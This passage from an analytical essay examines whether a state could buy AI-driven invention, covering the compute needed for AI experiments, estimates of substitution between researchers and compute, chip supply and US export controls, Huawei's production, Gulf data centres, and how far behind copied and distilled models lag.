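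DeepSeek's success is also weak evidence of what a small, rich state could do. It shows that taste in AI research can develop under an authoritarian government in a country with many good researchers, but not whether it can develop in a country with few.

A state with few researchers would have to attract them, and the United States currently does this best. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, and those at DeepSeek between $100,000 and $200,000. Adjusted for prices, the American salaries are still about twice as high. Epoch AI guesses that the higher pay is partly why the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

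If researchers stay in California mainly for the pay, any state with enough oil money could outbid it and buy research taste much as it buys chips. If they stay for the colleagues, or for the freedom to publish and to quit, a closed state would find them harder to recruit at any salary. The Gulf monarchies may be the clearest test, since they can match the pay without offering that freedom.

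## The computing power needed to test ideas

A state that hired a few researchers like Radford and gave each ten thousand AI assistants would still have to find out which of their ideas work. In AI research, this means training trial models, which requires chips. If the assistants spend most of their time waiting for results, adding more of them won't produce many more inventions.

### Why small tests mislead

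Researchers rarely try a new training method on a full-sized model, because one run can cost more than $100 million. They train much smaller models and hope that what helps there will also help at full size, but sometimes it doesn't. A trick that makes up for a weakness of small models doesn't help a large model that lacks it, and some methods make training unstable only above a certain size. A slight improvement in a small test may also be luck.

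Good methods can fail small tests too. Epoch AI gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a language model needs. When it was new in 2019, researchers tried it mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern, so its benefits were hard to see. It became important once models grew, and Google's large PaLM model used it.

Methods like this are "scale-dependent", meaning their benefit grows with the size of the training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the idea with invented numbers. A model design might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations but 4 times as efficient in a run of 10^25, which is 100,000 times larger. A laboratory with only enough computing power for the small run would see a 10% gain, and might prefer another method that gave a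 20% gain at that size but none in the larger run.

Efficiency gains often seem to depend on scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, has become 1.5 times as efficient each year at small scale and 2.5 times for the largest models. At those rates, small runs would become about 8 times as efficient over five years, and the largest nearly 100 times.

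Researchers can partly get around the problem by extrapolating. They train models of several small sizes, measure how well each predicts text, and project the trend to a larger model. Kaplan writes that this measure, called pretraining loss, can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The forecast doesn't cover reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code, and companies have published little about how results there change with scale. A state without a leading company's records would have to run many of these scaling tests itself.

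Testing ideas can cost more than the final run. Suppose a full-sized run costs $100 million and a laboratory has 1,000 ideas. Testing all of them at a thousandth of full size costs $100 million. Testing the best hundred at a hundredth of full size costs another $100 million, and so does testing the best ten at a tenth. The laboratory has spent $300 million on tests before it starts the final run. If AI assistants propose 10,000 ideas instead, the first round costs $1 billion, unless someone with good research judgment rejects nine-tenths of the ideas untested.

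### What the companies spend on experiments

Real budgets give testing an even larger share. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs of models it released. The other 90% paid for experiments, broadly defined to include basic research, making artificial training data and training models that were never released.

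Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their own spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared it with the estimated cost of training the models they had released:

| Company | Period | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $4.5 billion |
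| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $109 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $189 million |

The shares for the Chinese companies are rough because about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost comes from a single video model, which might have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. The figures also measure spending, not computation. Chips used for experiments are idle more often, while a researcher fixes a bug or waits for the next job, so experiments make up a smaller share of computation than of spending.

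Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend relatively less on experiments, because they can learn from the leaders what works. MiniMax fits this expectation. Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Z.ai doesn't clearly fit, and three companies are too few to show whether the expectation is right.

The reasoning is still sound. Most of the cost of a new model goes into finding out how to make it, and a follower who learns the answer can skip much of the search. Experimental compute therefore matters most for frontier innovation, and a state that only wants to catch up needs much less of it. Anthropic seems to think its own findings are worth protecting. METR reports that the company described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

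Spending a lot on experiments doesn't prove that experiments are a bottleneck, though. Companies might run so many because chips are cheaper than researchers, and might need far fewer experiments if they had a million good researchers to plan them.

### Whitfill and Wu's two estimates

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), the best-known study of this question, estimates the elasticity of substitution between researchers and research compute using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. AI did little research in those years, so the labour in the data is human.

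Their method relies on prices. A company that can easily replace people with chips will do so when chips become cheaper relative to wages, and a company that can't will go on buying the two in much the same proportions. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimated σ, the elasticity, from this equation:

ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r)

When wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, research compute per employee rises by an estimated 2.58%, with a standard error of 0.34 percentage points. A rise of more than 1% means that researchers and compute are good substitutes, so on this estimate a state could make up for scarce experimental compute with plenty of AI labour.

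Whitfill and Wu then tried a different idea of what research needs. Perhaps it depends on how many experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models. A company whose models grow tenfold needs ten times the compute to run the same number of such experiments. They allowed for this by adding training compute, T, to the equation:

ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) × ln(T)

The estimate fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of large experiments grows with them.

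The same history supports both answers because compute became much cheaper while large experiments became much more expensive. If a chip-hour costs a tenth of what it did, but the largest models take a thousand times as much computing, a full-sized experiment costs a hundred times as much. The companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. Viewed as buyers of chips, they seem to have switched to the cheaper input, as people do with substitutes, but viewed as buyers of large experiments, they seem to have paid more and more for something they couldn't do without.

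Neither version is clearly right. The raw-compute version has somewhat better data. But adding training compute to the equation lowered σ from 2.58 to roughly zero, and if only raw compute mattered, σ should have stayed about the same.

The large-experiments version has a worse problem. Whitfill and Wu had no year-by-year figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. This assumption fixes in advance the number of large experiments, one of the two inputs they wanted to study. They acknowledge that it could make the estimate "badly wrong". The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the equation's very close fit to the data means little.

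Denain and Wu's later figures also make the assumption look doubtful, since they put research compute at about nine times the compute used for final training runs. But the two papers may separate research from training differently. Any constant ratio of research to training compute would give the same σ, though σ would differ if the ratio changed over the decade.

There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis in several ways, for example with DeepMind alone and without 2024, and describe the results as qualitatively similar every time. That is a little generous, because when they calculated the price of compute differently, the raw-compute estimate dropped to 0.89, which is too close to 1 to show whether compute and researchers are substitutes.

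A year later, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the findings "inconclusive". They cite poor data and point out that nobody knows whether the need for experimental compute grows as training runs do. A company could find out by giving randomly chosen teams more people or more chips, but this would be expensive. It would be cheaper to vary the amount of AI labour instead, and cheapest to ask managers how much faster they would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

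In OpenAI's survey of its own staff, respondents would have given up 40% of headcount but only 30% of compute to keep their agents. A small cut in compute therefore seems to hurt about 1.4 times as much as an equal percentage cut in staff. But the question concerned modest cuts, and a state with a million AI researchers would be far outside anyone's experience.

### How low is the ceiling?

Sceptics of very fast AI progress often borrow a figure from manufacturing, where one study estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and machinery at about 0.7. Davidson replies to them in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note that he calls rough.

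If the elasticity is below 1 and the stock of chips is fixed, adding researchers can speed up AI progress only up to a limit. The table shows the speed of progress, relative to today's, when labour grows and compute does not. It uses the formula in the note and assumes that the two inputs are equally important at the start.

| Elasticity (σ) | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited labour |
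|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |

Davidson finds a maximum speed-up below 10 implausible and doubts one below 30, which puts σ between about 0.83 and 1. Unlimited brilliant researchers could improve every part of the software, design better experiments and stop failing ones early, and it is hard to believe that this would speed up progress only sixfold. A washing-machine factory has fewer such opportunities, so the figure from manufacturing is a poor guide.

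Such an estimate is also a poor guide for other reasons. Economists usually estimate these elasticities where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, but a state with millions of AI researchers would change it by a factor of thousands. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, because firms gradually reorganise around whatever they have plenty of. Fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks.

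The estimates also include the effect of more workers but not of better ones. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster a company would progress if all its researchers were as good as its best instead of its median. Their median answer was six times. If that is even roughly right, replacing ordinary researchers with excellent ones would speed up progress as much as unlimited labour could under the manufacturing figure. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but unlike the manufacturing figure, they are about AI research.

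In Davidson's view, research needs experiments, and needs compute only to run them. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and that greater efficiency doesn't let the same chips run more of these. But training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer of these large experiments at the end of the past decade than at the beginning. Davidson argues that progress should have slowed down if it depended on them.

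That argument is weaker if progress came partly from larger training runs. Epoch AI suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from using a few scale-dependent methods at larger scales. Those gains would have continued even as large experiments became scarcer, because models grew each year, but they would stop if the stock of chips were fixed.

Davidson accepted in November 2026 that scale-dependent methods count against runaway progress on fixed hardware, but only slightly. Over ten years, a comparison of old and new methods includes much benefit from larger runs. Over a few months, runs hardly grow, so nearly all the measured gain comes from new methods. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months. Only the companies know whether they do, and Davidson asks them to publish the data.

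Researchers may also find improvements that need few large experiments, such as better training data or better software around a finished model. Compute is a hard limit only if a shortage of it prevents all such improvements. Davidson mentions that, with unlimited AI researchers, some could do an experiment's arithmetic in their heads, so labour would replace compute entirely. This illustrates the formula's limits but has no practical use for a ministry, because AI researchers also run on chips and running the experiment itself would take far less computing power.

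Despite his optimism, Davidson gives only a 10–40% chance that, even with the bottleneck, better software alone could match the effect of 100,000 times as much training compute within a year. The AI Futures Project estimated in 2025 that 1,000 times as much research talent would make AI progress 25 times faster. This corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.96 in the table, near the top of Davidson's range. Even so, the speedup would be 97.5% smaller than if progress rose in proportion to talent.

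Tadepalli uses another formula, proposed by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to:

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Here 1,000 times the labour gives about 45 times the speed. The guesses therefore range from about 5 times, using the figure from manufacturing, to 45 times, depending on how much AI labour can do with the same chips. In all these formulas, a state that doubles both its AI researchers and its experimental compute doubles its research effort.

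### States with chips and states without

Within AI research, then, the need for experiments does not preserve the advantage of open societies. If skilled labour can't replace compute, a country can't make up for a shortage of chips with freer universities or better scientists, so the size of its chip stock matters even more. The need for experiments limits a state with good models but few chips, whatever its politics.

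Suppose two states divide their chips in the same way between running AI researchers and testing ideas, but one has ten times as many chips. Greenblatt's formula suggests that the state with fewer chips would need AI researchers about 66 times as productive per chip to keep up. With the manufacturing figure of 0.71, no gain in productivity would be enough, because that state could reach at most 57% of its rival's existing speed. More efficient algorithms would reduce the disadvantage by letting experiments use less computing power, but the state with more chips could use the same algorithms if it discovered or copied them.

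Anthropic's experience supports the same conclusion. Kaplan still considers compute vital to AI research, although better algorithms have driven most recent progress. He wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. At $2 an hour for an H100 chip running at a third of its top speed, 10^26 operations would cost about $170 million, under 2% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Much of the rest went to serving customers, but a company that used its chips mainly for final training runs would need far fewer.

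This also helps explain the dispute over Anthropic's recent acceleration. According to Lorica, METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't account for it. Tadepalli's objection concerns the compute used to test ideas, which can grow rapidly while final training runs stay about the same size.

Epoch AI writes that many Chinese and open-model companies are "compute-poor" and find it harder to run experiments. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. DeepSeek's inventions show that a compute-poor company can still do original work. A democracy with excellent universities but few data centres would be in much the same position. It could download a good open model and have plenty of ideas, but still have to wait months to test them.

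A state also needs productive AI researchers to make good use of its chips. In Greenblatt's formula, a state whose AI researchers are a tenth as productive as its rival's gets only 28% as much research from the same number of chips. A closed state with huge data centres and a second-rate model would waste many of its experiments.

### Experiments that chips can't run

Outside AI research, invention is often limited by something other than computing power. For example, a state that wants new drugs to prevent heart attacks might have AI systems that design thousands of plausible molecules in a week, but hospitals that can run only 30 large trials at a time. If one candidate in ten works, each round of trials yields three drugs. Designing a million more molecules would help only if it led to a better choice of the 30. Better AI might raise the success rate to one in three, which would yield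 ten drugs a round, but even perfect choices would yield at most 30.

Each round also takes years. Suppose 10,000 people join a trial and half of them get the drug. Without it, 2% of them would have a heart attack each year, and the drug prevents a quarter of those. The trial will then see about 100 heart attacks a year in the untreated half and 75 in the treated half. By the usual statistical rules, the doctors need about 500 heart attacks in all for a 90% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so they must wait nearly three years, however much computing power they have.

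Enrolling more patients would shorten the trial. With 30,000 people, it takes about a year, so a populous country with well-run hospitals has an advantage over a small, rich one. The small country could pay foreign hospitals to enrol patients, as drug companies do. AI might also find a blood test that predicts heart attacks, which would let doctors end the trial much earlier. But researchers would first have to check the test against real heart attacks, which also takes a long trial.

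A state that wants to buy invention in medicine must pay for hospitals, laboratories and years of patients' time. Chips replace very little of this, because simulation works best where scientists already understand a system well enough to calculate what it will do, which is seldom true of a new drug in a human body. Established scientific countries keep more of their advantage in medicine than in AI research, since they already have the hospitals, and patients who trust them enough to volunteer.

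Chipmaking has similar delays. A silicon wafer takes roughly three months to pass through an advanced factory, so an engineer who changes an early step may wait that long to test the finished chip. AI can plan each round better and try many variations side by side, but if each round depends on the results of the last, only about four rounds fit in a year. A state that can't import the chips it needs for AI experiments would have to learn to make them at this pace.

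## Whether a state can obtain the chips and the models

Very few states can make advanced AI chips. The rest have to buy them, mostly from American companies, and since October 2022 the American government has tightened the limits on who may buy them, with some reversals. The fifth premise, that a state can get the chips and the models whatever its institutions, therefore depends on American government decisions as well as on money.

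### Who has the chips

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from 5% to 15%, mainly because researchers count different things. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) sorts large clusters by location and puts about 75% of their performance in the United States and 15% in China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate where chips have ended up since 2022. This newer estimate puts China's share at about 10%, including the chips it makes itself.

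Counting by owner gives a smaller share. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies held just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71%, up from 63% in early 2024.

| What is counted | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large clusters, by location | May 2025 | About 75% | 15% |
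| Chips acquired since 2022, by destination | October 2026 | 72% | About 10% |
| Chips, by the company that owns them | End of 2025 | 71% (five largest owners only) | Just over 5% |

Smuggling probably explains much of the difference between 5% and 10%, because the ownership figure leaves out chips that reached China illegally. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, where one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Google owned about 5 million, roughly a quarter of the world's total, so the world had about 20 million. Chinese companies legally owned about 5% of these, or a little over 1 million. Adding the smuggled chips brings China to about 1.7 million, or 8%.

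None of these figures includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad in China's total. According to press reports that Anthropic cites, Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted American chips in South-East Asia. Figures by location count a chip in Malaysia as Malaysia's, and figures by ownership count it as its owner's, even if ByteDance uses it all day. There seems to be no good public estimate of how much compute China gets this way.

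### Buying, smuggling and renting American chips

In early 2026 the United States began to allow licensed sales to China of the H200, an older but still powerful Nvidia chip. Chinese customs officials at first blocked the imports, TIME reported. Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s by early March, when it reportedly stopped production to wait for Beijing's approval, according to IFP. Later that month, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said production would restart because the approvals had come through.

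The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until at least 2028 or 2029. The buyers had the money and the seller wanted the sale, so whether the sale went ahead depended almost entirely on two governments.

Smuggling gets around both of them. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. American prosecutors have also charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's computing power, but only about 3% of the world's. Deliveries could also stop after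 any arrest, so a ministry can't plan a national research programme around them.

Renting chips was easier than buying them, because American law covered their sale but not their remote use. That changed on 19 November 2026, when a new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American export-control agency, took effect. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips.

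Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, explains how the rule works. Anyone exporting advanced chips, to any country, now needs a licence if they know that the data centre receiving them will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

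The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is around 750 H100s, which is low compared with the tens of thousands of chips that leading companies train on. An operator can't stay under it by splitting a customer's chips across several sites, because the rule adds together data centres that share work over a network.

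The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned. If BIS enforces all this, Chinese companies will lose much of their rented compute in 2027. But the rule depends on what an exporter knows about the final customer, and a Chinese company that hides behind a chain of intermediaries may be hard to spot.

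### What Huawei can make

A state that can't buy foreign chips has to make its own, and China is the only rival of the United States with much hope of doing so. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Measured in H100-equivalents, the totals are 880,000 and 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

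The most serious shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Huawei has relied heavily on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much usable memory in 2028 as China could supply, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's, because by then its weak processors would be the larger problem.

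The processors are weak partly because export controls keep the best lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, out of China. SMIC, the company that manufactures Huawei's processors, fits about half as many transistors into a given area as Nvidia's Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC. Epoch AI doubts that Chinese lithography machines will change this before 2030. Huawei hopes to compensate by stacking layers of circuits, but its first stacked AI chip is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's.

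CFR goes further, claiming that even a hundredfold rise in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's numbers, since a hundredfold rise from 4% of Nvidia's current output would put Huawei at nearly four times that output. Epoch AI's 4% figure shows a large gap even without CFR's claim.

Huawei's disadvantage may be smaller in running AI researchers than in training them. Nvidia's B300 does about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as Huawei's best chip, but Epoch AI estimates that the two may be equal in memory bandwidth per dollar. Memory bandwidth often limits how fast a trained model can generate text. But Huawei will make only about 320,000 units of its best chip in 2026.

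The shortage also shows at individual sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images to estimate that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei's site cost about $6.4 billion and should reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

### Money, electricity and time

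Chinese companies also have much less to spend. Alibaba plans to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, about nine times as much per company per year. Sales won't soon make up the difference, since China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

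A government could pay instead. At the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for Huawei's best chip, the company's entire 2026 output would cost about $30 billion, which Beijing could afford without much trouble. The Chinese state is therefore limited by how many chips are made, not by poor financing as Alibaba is. A smaller country with Washington's permission to buy chips might not be able to pay for enough of them.

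Electricity is China's clearest advantage. Even Anthropic, which wants tighter controls, lists abundant and cheap energy among the strengths of Chinese laboratories. A laboratory with cheap power can tolerate inefficient chips, but it still has to obtain them.

The United States has the opposite problem. Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls the American lead in data centres fragile because of limited grid capacity, slow permits and political opposition. On 3 November 2026 voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 such measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). People in an open society can refuse to have a data centre nearby, and if enough Americans do, American companies may put more of their chips abroad.

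China may also become self-sufficient in chips during the 2030s. Epoch AI thinks the gap in compute is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, but is uncertain about the longer run. How much this matters depends on when AI can do a researcher's whole job. If that happens in 2027, as the AI Futures Project thinks likely, Chinese lithography machines will arrive too late to affect the first years of automated research. If Erdil's median date of 2040 is right, China has more than a decade to build its own industry.

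### Pooling the chips in one project

A country's total compute may matter less than how much a single project can use. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* makes this point with a scenario in which China has 15% of the world's compute and puts two-thirds of that share into one national effort. American compute would remain divided among rival companies, many of which use it for other things. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to users other than the leading AI developers.

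Epoch AI's later figures make the scenario less alarming. Two-thirds of China's 1.7 million H100-equivalents would be about 1.1 million, while OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million. So in 2025 a Chinese national project could have seriously competed with one American company but would still have been smaller. The United States also has far more compute left to pool.

Pooling also has drawbacks. Huxiu's *美国AI专家实地考察中国实验室* (2026), a Chinese account of a visit by Western AI specialists to 14 laboratories and robotics companies, reports that more than half of China's AI compute runs models for consumers and businesses. Moving it to research would mean switching off services that millions of people use. The chips also come from different manufacturers, run different software and are spread across many sites, so combining them for one large training run would be difficult.

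The visitors credited Chinese laboratories' efficient use of chips to fierce competition and the habit of publishing methods. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA), for example, spread through the whole Chinese industry within a year. A national project would have more chips than any of these laboratories, but it might lack the competition and publishing that the visitors credited.

### The Gulf states

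The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia come closest to the state in the original argument, because they have plenty of money and energy but no large body of researchers. Epoch AI's 2025 list of clusters includes a planned campus in Abu Dhabi that would draw five gigawatts of power by about 2030 and hold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. That is as many as the world had at the end of 2025, though the estimate is very rough and the world will have many more chips by the time the campus is finished. In Saudi Arabia, the company Humain plans to install several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years, beginning with 18,000.

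Control of these chips is divided. The Emirati company G42 is to build the Abu Dhabi campus and operate it with several American companies, and OpenAI is the planned user of its first gigawatt. The US government decides which chips may go there. The November rule restored licence requirements for several groups of countries, one of which includes both the UAE and Saudi Arabia. A ruler who wants to buy invention needs chips that G42 or Humain can use as they like, because renting chips to OpenAI brings in money but leaves OpenAI owning the research.

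A host government could seize the chips, since it controls the land and the power supply. It could probably do this only once, because it would get no more chips afterwards. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, a state that got a tenth of one year's chips and no more after that would, two years later, own about 1% of the computing power of all chips sold by then.

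The Gulf is also a risky place for data centres. When war in Iran threatened shipping through the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, Epoch AI wrote that a long crisis could disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

Neither country is an open society, yet both can expect to receive chips that Washington denies to China. American controls therefore keep computing power from rivals rather than from closed states in general, and they give friendly autocrats a strong reason to stay friendly. The fifth premise is false for China today, and it holds for the Gulf monarchies only while Washington allows the exports.

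It is too early to say what the Gulf monarchies will get for their money. The strongest models are still American and the best open models are Chinese, so even a Gulf state with complete control of its chips would for now be running an AI researcher developed abroad.

### How far behind the available models are

A state can rent an American model, but its maker can cut off access at any time. It can also download an open model, whose weights anyone may copy, or train its own. The supply of open models may not last. Anthropic writes that Chinese laboratories now seem to keep their best models to themselves, and Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has moved further towards closed releases.

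American law now regulates the sale of model weights less than the sale of chips. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule abolished an export-control category for model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce. Companies mostly decide for themselves whether to sell their weights, and they don't sell copies of their best models.

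Most recent estimates put the best Chinese models six to nine months behind the best American ones. Huxiu gives six to eight months, and the Institute for Progress about eight. In late November 2026, Ahmed warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months.

The Next Web (2026) gives a much smaller figure, reporting from Stanford University's AI Index that the performance gap had "collapsed to 2.7%" by March 2026. On a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers, the best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one 1,464. The 2.7% appears to be the difference between these scores divided by the lower one. That percentage means very little, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If the points work like chess ratings, voters preferred the American model about 56% of the time. This advantage is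 real but small, and it concerns short conversations more than research.

In research, eight months can make a big difference. OpenAI's agents doubled their unaided success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks between March and October 2026. If a state's model is seven months behind at this kind of work, about half as many of its attempts succeed, and its researchers spend twice as much time checking for each good result. This would matter most to a state short of researchers.

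The lag matters less outside AI research. Chemistry and engineering have far more open problems than the leaders' AI systems can work on at once, so a state could still find a new battery material with an older model. It is much less likely to find a new way of training models before a rival with more and better AI researchers does.

### Inventing, copying and distillation

Epoch AI examines three ways for a laboratory to keep up with rivals that have ten times its compute. The laboratory can invent better methods, copy its rivals' methods, or train on the outputs of their models. Each approach has to help the laboratory much more than it helps the rivals.

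Invention is the only one of the three that could put the poorer laboratory ahead. DeepSeek shows that this can happen, but Epoch AI thinks invention favours richer laboratories on the whole, because they can afford more experiments and higher salaries.

Copying a new model can be quick. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several companies produced their own within months, helped in part by knowing that such a model was possible. Epoch AI estimates that one of these, DeepSeek-R1, took 4 × 10^24 operations to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as many.

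Even if a laboratory learns the leader's training method on the day a model is released, it still needs perhaps three months to train its own, and the leader keeps improving its models in the meantime. The leader can also copy its followers, especially those that publish their methods and weights. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they haven't learned most of what they need by copying.

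Distillation, which means training one model on another's output, helps the most and needs little data. About 4 billion tokens of DeepSeek-R1's output are enough to distil it into a smaller model, and MiniMax may have taken 100 billion from Claude. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 62% on a test of graduate-level science, against 71.5% for R1. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored only 34%, so a much smaller copy loses a good deal of the original's ability.

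Test scores may overstate how capable the copies are, because a company can train them for particular tests. Distillation also can't replace all the trial and error by which a model learns to reason, so the laboratory still has to build training exercises and pay for the chips to run them. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation makes a tenfold gap several times smaller but doesn't close it. It concludes that poorer laboratories probably can't make up the whole difference by any of these means, but admits that the evidence is thin.

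The visit to the Chinese laboratories gives a rough check on this. Huxiu reports that China has about an eighth of the compute the United States can deploy, and that its laboratories get four to seven times as much capability from each unit of compute as the usual scaling trends predict. Dividing the eightfold gap by four to seven leaves a gap of 1.1 to 2 times, which fits with Chinese models being a little behind.

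The visitors attribute this mainly to clever engineering. But they calculated the factor by comparing the models' actual performance with their expected performance, so it includes the effects of everything unmeasured, such as distillation and smuggled or rented chips. In September 2026 American agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, while analysts interviewed for *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) said this was not the only explanation. Both are probably right, but the proportions matter because China can sustain the gain if it came mostly from engineering, whereas American companies may be able to stop it if it came mostly from distillation.

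Efficient Chinese models could let a state run many more AI researchers on the same budget, if it has work that models of that level can do. By Huxiu's figures, DeepSeek's V4-Pro costs between an eleventh and a twenty-eighth as much to run as Anthropic's models of similar ability.

### Models that the leaders keep to themselves

Nobody can distil a model they can't use. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and OpenAI proved theorems with models it had not released. A company can go further and reserve its best model for its own research.

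Suppose a leader uses a new model internally for four months before releasing it, and copiers need another eight months to match it. The copiers are a year behind the model that does the leader's research. If that model doubles the pace of the leader's progress, a one-year lag represents as much progress as a two-year lag did before. The gap grows even though nobody has bought more chips and the copiers work as fast as before.

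In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that the benefit AI companies get from using their own best models for research was "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", and expected this to change within a few years. METR's October assessment of Anthropic suggests that it may already have changed there. Anthropic thinks that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it stopped both distillation and the evasion of chip controls. This estimate is optimistic and Anthropic would profit from such a lead, but the estimate is plausible given the arithmetic above.

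Keeping a model back is expensive, though. Customers pay for the leading companies' chips, and a company that withholds its best model for a year may lose them to a competitor that releases its own. Competition between American companies therefore helps China to keep up. A government project with a guaranteed budget wouldn't face this pressure, and could keep its models secret for as long as its security held. A state that stole the weights would get the finished AI researcher at once, without having to invent, copy or distil anything. It would still need enough chips to run the model, and would have to steal again when the next one appeared.

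### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

In an essay for Forethought, Davidson asks whether, once AI can do all human work, a country with such a lead could outgrow the rest of the world without attacking anybody, until it produced nearly all the world's output. The answer depends on whether growth keeps speeding up. If two economies each grow by 10% a year and one is twice as large, it stays twice as large.

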